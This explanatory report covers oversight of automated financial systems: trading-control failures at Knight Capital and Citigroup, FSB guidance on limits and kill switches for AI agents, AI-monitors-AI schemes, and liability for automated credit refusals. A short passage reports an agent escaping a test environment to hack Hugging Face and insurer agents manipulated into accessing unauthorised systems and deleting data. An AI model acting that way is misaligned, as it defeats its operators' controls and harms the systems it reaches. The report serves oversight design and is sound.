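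Banks therefore use an escalation rule, which sends only the most suspicious payments to staff. The table assumes that 100 of the 50,000 payments are wrong. The figures in the last column are invented, but any rule that is better than chance but imperfect would produce a similar pattern.

| Share sent to staff | Payments reviewed | Reviewers needed | Wrong payments that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
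| 100% | 50,000 | 357 | 0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 36 | 10 |
| 1% | 500 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 50 | Fewer than 1 | 80 |

If the rule selects 1% of payments for review, four people can do the work. Of the 500 payments they open, 60 (12%) are wrong, compared with 0.08% of the rest, so the rule uses their time well. But they can't catch the other 40 wrong payments, however careful they are, because the rule didn't select them. Their records will still look excellent, since they cover only the selected payments.

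The bank can estimate how many errors the rule misses by checking a random sample of the payments the rule lets through. Checking 200 a day would take about one and a half more reviewers and find about one wrong payment every six days. A year of checks would be enough for the estimate, but this method is far too slow to stop a new fault on the day it begins.

When decisions are this fast, people exercise most of their control in advance, by setting the system's goal, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop. People have done this longest in stock markets.

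### The rules for trading algorithms

Algorithms make an estimated 60–70% of trades, according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. An algorithm can send an order in less than a thousandth of a second, so regulators have never expected a person to approve each one.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally keep direct control of them, even when the orders come from a client's software. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls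 comply with the rule.

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, which has applied since January 2018, is more detailed. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. They also need a throttle, which switches an algorithm off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. While the algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. Each firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market, though it can't undo trades that have already gone through.

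### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share brokers, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

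Power Peg was supposed to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's full order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

On 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. In the 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, the router responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of its own, and traded 397 million shares. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

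By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. Cancelling the remaining orders could not undo these trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute, and merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

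People had several chances to prevent or limit Knight Capital's loss. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. Its tool for monitoring positions produced no automatic alerts and depended on somebody watching a screen. Staff had no adequate instructions for responding to such an incident, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

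Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any control that could block orders. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have reached that limit in less than a second. A limit on the size of each order would have done little, because the orders were small.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's error, by contrast, began with a single enormous order. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the number into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority published their accounts of the incident in May 2024.

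A pop-up window displayed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed the whole list at once. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Meanwhile, share prices in several European countries dropped sharply. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and the two authorities fined it a total of £61.6 million.

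The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block, which would have rejected the entire basket whatever the trader clicked. A warning that can be dismissed relies on human review, and here the only reviewer was the person who had made the mistake. Under the EU standard, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU, a firm can send an order its controls have blocked only if its risk staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it. The monitoring desk was a second human safeguard, but it took too long to escalate alerts.

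The algorithm's slow pace contained the damage. It had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader stepped in. If it had sold at full speed, the trader would have noticed the mistake just as quickly but would have had far less left to cancel.

### Setting limits for an AI agent

The FSB's June 2026 draft warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. An agent might depart from what the firm intended without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

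Many of the draft's suggestions resemble the controls on trading. The Financial Stability Board advised firms to give each agent its own identifier, so that staff can tell which agent did what, and to define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval. Approval should cover high-risk actions and any step outside the agent's original scope. For agents that handle money, the draft suggested requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and denying agents direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. Firms could also restrict an agent's contact with data, other systems and other agents until they were confident it was safe.

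For an agent that pays a bank's suppliers, a manager might write the following instructions:

- **Goal:** pay approved suppliers' invoices by the due date.
- **Limits:** no more than $10,000 per payment or $200,000 a day, and no changes to suppliers' account details.
- **Stopping rule:** suspend all payments if more than 2% of them bounce within an hour.

The daily limit matters because it caps the total, as Knight's $2 million limit would have done. An approval threshold of $10,000 would not stop 5,000 wrong payments of $2,000 each.

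Limits are harder to write for agents than for trading algorithms. A broker can cap the price and size of an order, but many of the things an agent does when it answers complaints or amends customers' records have no obvious quantity to cap. Its managers have to list the actions they will allow, and may not think of everything. An agent can also misinterpret its goal. If it is told to reduce the number of overdue invoices, it could pay ones that the bank disputes. The draft recommends logs that would include how the agent interpreted success, which might reveal such a misunderstanding before an auditor finds the payments.

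In October, the FSB strengthened this advice in its final report, adding risk-based triggers for approval and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. CNA links policymakers' growing concern to a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study from a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

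The FSB also dropped its comparison of agents with employees. If a firm can't count on an agent to ask before doing something strange, it has to rely more on written limits and specify in advance when the agent must ask.

Those triggers also have to create no more requests than staff can review. An agent that takes 12 steps to process each of 5,000 invoices a day takes 60,000 steps a day. A trigger that stopped 1% of those steps at random would create 600 requests for approval and hold up about one invoice in nine. At three minutes each, reviewing the requests would take more than four people. If a firm sets its triggers too cautiously, its reviewers may approve everything to clear the queue.

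### Using software to monitor software

As firms deploy more agents, the FSB expects them to need software that monitors the agents and alerts staff. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO, their international body, calls "AI as a judge".

In the bank with 50,000 payments and 100 errors, a monitor might catch 90 of the errors and wrongly flag 1% of the correct payments. Staff would receive 589 alerts a day, 499 of them false. Four people could almost keep up. They would see 90 of the errors, compared with 60 under the escalation rule in the table, for roughly the same amount of work.

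This assumes that the monitor can recognise all of the agent's errors equally well. If both run on the same language model, they may misread the same invoices. Suppose the monitor therefore can't detect 40 of the 100 errors but still catches 90% of the other 60. It would find 54, fewer than the escalation rule, and staff couldn't tell from its alerts that it was catching fewer errors. A simpler monitor that compares every payment with the bank's list of approved accounts might be more useful, because its errors would be largely unrelated to the agent's.

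In *Response to Consultation*, Shankar S makes a broader version of this criticism. In several of the draft's examples, the system itself or other software prompts a person to step in, so a confident error may not trigger a prompt. Shankar S proposes that firms ask whether the trigger for intervention, the information the overseer receives, and the means of stopping the system are independent of the system. Where they are not, the firm should treat the oversight as part of the system and add other safeguards.

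Confidence scores are still useful. The escalation rule in the first example could rely entirely on them and still send reviewers files with 150 times the error rate of the rest. The objection is to using them alone. A bank can add triggers that don't depend on the agent, such as a first payment to a new account or a daily total above the usual range, and take the figures from its own ledger. The final report's risk-based triggers would answer the objection only if firms measure risk in a similar way.

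Shankar S also pointed to a danger for the whole financial system. If many banks use the same underlying model and use its confidence scores to decide when people review its decisions, a fault in those scores could cause more errors and fewer alerts at all the banks at once. No single bank would see anything unusual in its own alerts.

### How strict should the rules be?

The firms that would have to follow such advice want it to stay flexible. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms through three regional bodies, asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent tests may work just as well without manual steps that add nothing. It also wanted the FSB's case studies to remain illustrations,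 consistent with the FSB's stated aim of offering a non-binding menu of practices. It warned that inconsistent expectations across jurisdictions add cost for global firms and could lead to conflicting or duplicate requirements.

This argument is partly right. Nobody benefits when an employee spends three minutes approving the summary of an internal meeting, and the employee could use that time to review a suspicious payment. But the argument depends on the firm classifying the use correctly, and the firm saves money if it classifies more uses as low-risk.

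Better Markets objected that a voluntary "menu" may simply endorse whatever a firm was already doing, and argued that national authorities should turn the practices into enforceable expectations. It considers speed the distinctive danger of agents because harm can spread faster than people can stop or correct it. It proposed a strong presumption against full autonomy for agents that act on customers' funds or make legally significant decisions about consumers, which a firm could overcome only with a documented justification.

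The two positions are partly compatible, because GFMA's examples are internal and low-risk, while the presumption Better Markets wants would cover only high-stakes uses. They differ mainly on who decides which uses are high-stakes and what happens to a firm that misclassifies one. The final report keeps the practices voluntary, as GFMA wanted, but moves some way towards Better Markets on substance.

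Binding rules did not prevent the incidents at Knight and Citigroup. The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed, and Citigroup's British business was subject to the detailed technical standard. The rules did give the authorities grounds for a fine, which voluntary guidance alone would not have done. A more prescriptive rule might not have helped at Knight either. Knight already had a limit on the account, so a rule that only required one would have made no difference. The SEC would have had to check whether the limit could block an order.

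### What an examiner can test

An examiner can check whether the limits on an automated agent are enforced. If the agent may pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000, the bank could submit one for $10,001 in a test environment and show that the payment system rejects it, so the limit doesn't depend only on the agent's instructions. The examiner can also ask who chose $10,000, who can raise it, and how often staff have waived it. If the bank has given the agent new tools since it set the limits, someone should have reviewed the limits.

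Stopping the agent is a separate test. Stephen T, another individual who responded to the FSB, argued that for important or high-risk agents, firms should design, measure and test their ability to switch the agent off, with a target for the time between the decision and complete deactivation. The time before the decision counts as well. The most that an agent can send before it stops is roughly:

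spending rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

If an agent can spend $50,000 a minute, its monitor takes four minutes to raise an alert, staff take five to confirm the problem, and the shutdown takes one, the bank could lose $500,000. At night, when the person on call needs 25 minutes to respond and decide, it could lose $1.5 million. A bank that will accept a loss of no more than $500,000 has to limit the agent to about $16,700 a minute at night or let the monitor stop it automatically. An automatic stop would reduce the possible loss to $250,000 and leave the person on call to decide only whether to restart the agent, but false alarms would also hold up genuine payments.

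An examiner can compare each of these times with the results of a test, preferably one the bank ran at an inconvenient hour. The test should cover any work the agent has passed to other agents, which may carry on after the first one stops. It should also cover the restart. If the agent was halfway through a batch of 300 payments, staff need to find out which ones went out, or the bank may pay some suppliers twice. Firms that use several AI vendors may need several such tests, because the vendors' safety controls and logs often work differently and do not transfer from one to another, according to GFMA.

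The logs need testing too. Ramasamy S, who also wrote to the FSB, distinguished between reconstructing what a system did from evidence and accepting the system's own report. An examiner who draws 50 payments from the agent's log can check whether each one stayed within the limits, but cannot find payments missing from the log. Drawing the 50 from the bank's ledger avoids this problem. The examiner can then trace each payment to an agent's identifier, the limits in force at the time and any approval it needed. A payment with no matching entry in the log would be the most important finding of the visit.

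## Who answers for an automated decision that goes wrong?

A bank that can trace a wrong payment to a particular agent still has to determine which people are responsible. Suppose a lender buys its scoring model from a vendor. The vendor updates the model, and the new version treats a blank employment date as unemployment. Over two weeks, the lender refuses 400 applicants whom the old version would have accepted, and one clerk approves every refusal.

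Four parties may have to answer for this, and each faces a different test.

| Party | What someone would have to show | How opacity gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | It broke a legal duty, for instance by discriminating or by giving applicants the wrong reasons | Nobody may be able to say which inputs led to the refusals |
| The senior manager in charge of lending | The manager did less than a reasonable person in that job would have done | The manager can say that nobody could have foreseen the fault |
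| The clerk | The clerk approved refusals that a careful reviewer would have questioned | The clerk may have seen nothing to suggest that the score was wrong |
| The vendor | The update fell short of what the contract promised | The lender may be unable to tell a faulty update from a change in its applicants |

Each party's responsibility is a separate question. The lender can owe its customers accurate reasons even if every employee behaved sensibly, and the vendor can be at fault without owing the customers anything. The model's opacity matters less for some duties than for others. For example, an authority can check whether the lender's refusal notices gave specific reasons without knowing what went wrong inside the model.

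### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

An American lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

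The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply write "length of employment." For the 400 applicants, that would accurately describe what the model did, and those with steady jobs would see at once that something was wrong. If the lender's explanation tool listed income instead, the notice would be false and the fault harder to find.

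The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a system awards points. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
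|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 30 |

The main reason is credit history under the first method, where the applicant is 20 points short, and income under the second, where the applicant is 30 points short. A lender can therefore truthfully give the same person different main reasons, even with a system that anyone can read.

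A model with 500 decision trees awards no separate points for income, so the lender has to rely on a post-hoc explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on such models. In 2022, it said that lenders could not use a model's complexity to excuse vague or missing reasons. In 2023, it added that a lender could not pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if the real reason was not listed. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the circulars only interpreted the law.

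The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The most important for automated lending removes "disparate impact", meaning a neutral policy that leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group.

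This change makes a model's opacity a bigger obstacle. An authority can find unequal outcomes by comparing thousands of decisions, even if nobody knows why the model made them. But to prove intentional discrimination, it needs evidence about the reasons for those decisions. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to keep the rule from taking effect, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

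### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court. An expert advised the judges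 that she needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

The EU judges disagreed. They held that CK had a right to an explanation she could understand of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that complex calculations did not excuse a company from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, but the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

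Accountability requires a company to explain the calculation it actually used, and a plausible account of a different one does not satisfy the law. The score that Dun & Bradstreet showed CK did not match the refusal, and the judges said that if the company had used a different assessment for the phone operator, it would have to explain the difference.

The judges also ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court and let it decide how much the applicant may see. An authority may therefore be able to examine a formula that the applicant never sees. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law did not allow this.

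The phone operator turned CK away, but the duty to explain fell on the company that supplied the score. This follows from the SCHUFA judgment, under which a score can itself be the decision. Austria's data protection authority has since upheld a complaint against another credit agency, KSV1870, over an automated calculation the agency passed on in a case involving an energy company. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented the customer, published the decision.

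### What three authorities could prove

An authority that suspects that an automated system treats people badly can examine outcomes, the firm's procedures or what the firm told its customers. Authorities in New York, Massachusetts and Hamburg have each built a case mainly on one of these, with different results.

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs made the card's lending decisions, and its state regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, investigated whether they discriminated against women. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, in which women and men with equivalent credit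 characteristics had similar outcomes. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could also identify the factors behind its decision, such as debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

The New York State Department of Financial Services found no unlawful discrimination, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Customers could not see how the model reached its decisions, but the Department could, because the bank had kept the data and could explain individual decisions. The law required the bank to explain a refusal, but not a low limit. The finding does not establish that the card was fair to women, because the analysis compared people with similar credit histories. The Department acknowledged that those histories can themselves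 reflect past discrimination.

Earnest, a student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested them. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, states that Earnest's written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve any exception to its model's recommendations. Until 2018, however, it states that underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, and that Earnest had no practice for recording these decisions.

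The refusal notices also sometimes gave the wrong reason. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational factors the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree, and they picked another reason if the real one was missing. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the model worked. This is close to the practice the CFPB's 2023 circular had warned against, and Massachusetts pursued Earnest over it two months after the CFPB withdrew the circular.

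Most of these allegations concern things that Earnest did not do or did not write down, so the state could make them without explaining a complex model. One allegation depended on outcomes. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state called this a breach of federal credit law and an unfair practice under its own consumer law. The federal argument would be harder to make under the CFPB's new rule, but the rule does not change the state's law.

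Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, had the least to prove, because it could establish the violation by reading a company's replies to applicants. The financial company had automatically refused several people's credit card applications despite their good credit. The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) announced a fine of €492,000 for failing to explain the refusals, not for the refusals themselves. The company's answers were so general that the applicants could not follow the decisions, according to the *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026). Berlin's commissioner had taken a similar approach to a bank that would not explain an automated credit card refusal (BlnBDI, 2023).

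The Hamburg company accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because it cooperated. The company and the commissioner worked out wording that explained refusals to applicants while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. But a fine for poor explanations does not establish whether the applicants should have been given cards. A company that refused good customers for a bad reason could avoid this penalty by explaining the reason clearly.

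### Making a manager answer for the model

All three cases were against firms. Four legal scholars, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner, Ross Buckley and Brian Tang, have argued that named individuals should answer for AI too. They first argued this in a 2020 working paper, which Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues summarise in *Regulating AI in Finance*, and then in a 2021 journal article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues).

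To penalise a firm or its staff, a regulator usually has to prove negligence or ill intent. Buckley and colleagues expect this to become harder when the regulator cannot establish how a system works. They would therefore make senior managers responsible for the AI in their areas, just as they are for staff and contractors. Each manager would have to investigate a system and its data before the firm adopted it, and be able to explain its functions, limits and risks for as long as the firm used it. In some cases, an independent committee would add expertise, but management and the board would remain responsible.

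This would remove the "black box" defence, in which a manager says that nobody could explain the model, because the manager would be admitting to having used an unexplainable model. The authority could concentrate on the manager's actions, which usually leave more evidence than the model's operation.

The proposal is less clear about a manager who did everything right. Suppose the lender's manager had tested the scoring model and obtained the vendor's promise to give notice before any update, but the vendor then changed the model without telling anyone. Zetzsche and colleagues write that managers will be responsible even if the AI does not perform as it should, but also that due diligence and explainability will be "the keys to their personal defence". This manager would answer for the 400 refusals under the first statement, but probably not under the second.

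Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime follows the second approach. It began with banks in 2016 and has since spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve a firm's senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that they did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

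Regulators can hold an executive responsible for a failure involving ordinary software. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the system's supplier properly. The authority did not have to show that he could have found the technical faults himself.

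The FCA has considered whether the regime still works when AI makes more of the decisions. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance, and the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on 6 July. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent argued for changing the regime's accountability model. The review agreed that the regime remains robust where AI works in what it calls "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes".

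That wording leaves out more autonomous systems. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies when firms distribute decisions across several systems. If one agent reads the application, another checks for fraud and a third sets the price, three managers might each show that their own part worked as intended even though the customer got the wrong outcome. The review also recommends that firms demonstrate results through continuous monitoring instead of one-time validation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) predicts that the regime itself will stay as it is, with clarification for autonomous AI.

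### When the nearest person takes the blame

The wrong person can be held responsible when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. Her examples include pilots who had to take over suddenly when an aircraft's automation disengaged.

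The lender's clerk fits this description. The clerk's name is on all 400 refusals, and Britain's conduct rules require most bank employees to act with due skill, care and diligence. But if the clerk handles 10,000 applications in a 150-hour month, they have 54 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the lender needed at least 11 more clerks. Whoever decided to employ only one made careful review impossible, and disciplining the clerk would not change that.

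Senior manager regimes partly address this question by placing responsibility on people who can set staffing levels, choose the model, or refuse to use it. A regulator can then ask, for example, why a lender had only one clerk reviewing automated decisions. That is a budget question, and nobody needs to understand the model to answer it.

The same objection can apply to a senior manager, who may understand a vendor's language model as little as the clerk understands the score. Buckley and colleagues answer that personal liability gives managers a strong incentive to improve their controls, and that a firm can keep the power to switch a system off. This answer is persuasive if the manager had the time and authority to switch the system off, but weaker if the board insisted on the system and gave the manager no means of testing it. A reasonable-steps test protects a manager in that position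 to some extent, because the regulator has to consider what someone in the job could have done.

Buckley and colleagues accept that heavy personal liability could drive good managers away from AI or leave the work to less thoughtful people. They suggest combining individual duties with some that the whole board shares. Liability may also encourage managers to collect signatures from everyone below them, which would again leave the clerk to take the blame for the system's failures.

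### Records that connect a decision to people

Who deserves the blame for the 400 refusals depends on facts that only records can supply.

| Record | What it might show about one refusal | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The vendor's new model went live on 3 March | Whether the update caused the refusal |
| Inputs | The applicant left the employment date blank | Whether the applicant, the lender's form or the model introduced the error |
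| Output | A 14% risk of default, against a cut-off of 10% | Whether the software or a person determined the outcome |
| Reviewer | The clerk spent 54 seconds on the file and opened only the summary | Whether the clerk could have noticed the error |
| Reasons | The notice gave "length of employment" | Whether the lender told the applicant the truth |
| Approvals | A manager accepted automatic updates without testing them | Who could have prevented the fault |

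With the first three records, the lender could run all 400 applications through both versions and show that the update had changed the result. The last three connect that fault to people. The approvals are the most neglected, because they concern meetings held and contracts signed long before the applicant applied.

The Earnest settlement is a good indication of the records an authority will ask for. For each application, Earnest must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the outcome, the price, and the loan's repayment history. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters and dates of use, and document every decision in which a person assesses an applicant's creditworthiness. The settlement doesn't explicitly require these records to name the person, but a record without a name would be of little use in establishing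 who answers for the decision.

Earnest must keep its records of decisions for four years. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, but applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the third year after a refusal, an applicant could therefore still sue, but the lender could lawfully have deleted the evidence needed to decide the case.

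The timing of the record also matters. A reason the clerk entered before the refusal went out is evidence of what the clerk thought, whereas a reason a compliance officer wrote after a complaint may be accurate but is an interpretation.

### When the vendor holds the records

The lender may be unable to fill in the first row of that table. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the lender sees only the applications it sends and the scores it gets back, so it may not know that anything changed on 3 March.

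Under American law, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the reasons, even if it has to get them from the vendor. EU law can require the vendor itself to explain when its score is itself the decision, as it did with Dun & Bradstreet. If the vendor only supplies software that the lender runs, the lender will normally have to give the explanation.

A contract can move some of the cost to the vendor, but the lender keeps its duties to its customers and supervisor. Suppose each of the 400 applicants had a 5% risk of default. Using the earlier car loan figures, the lender lost an expected profit of £300 on each, or £120,000 in total. Contacting the applicants and reassessing their cases costs another £80,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at its annual fee of £50,000, the lender bears at least £150,000 of the £200,000 total. To recover the £50,000, it must prove that the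 update breached the contract, and the vendor holds the best evidence of that.

A lender can negotiate for notice of updates, access to old versions, help explaining decisions, and a right to inspect the vendor's records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to include rights of access, inspection and audit in technology contracts that support critical or important functions. A right to inspect is of limited use if the vendor has not kept the version that made the decision.

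Under the GDPR, a data protection authority, unlike a lender, can demand all the information it needs from a vendor that processes data on another company's behalf, and the authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy. The vendor therefore can't refuse a request merely because its formula is confidential.

A small lender may have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, but it can still keep its own copy of every input and score. It can also send the same 50 invented applications to the model each morning. If one of them had a blank employment date, its score would have jumped on 3 March. The lender would not have known why, but it could have stopped using the model that day and had dated evidence to show the vendor.
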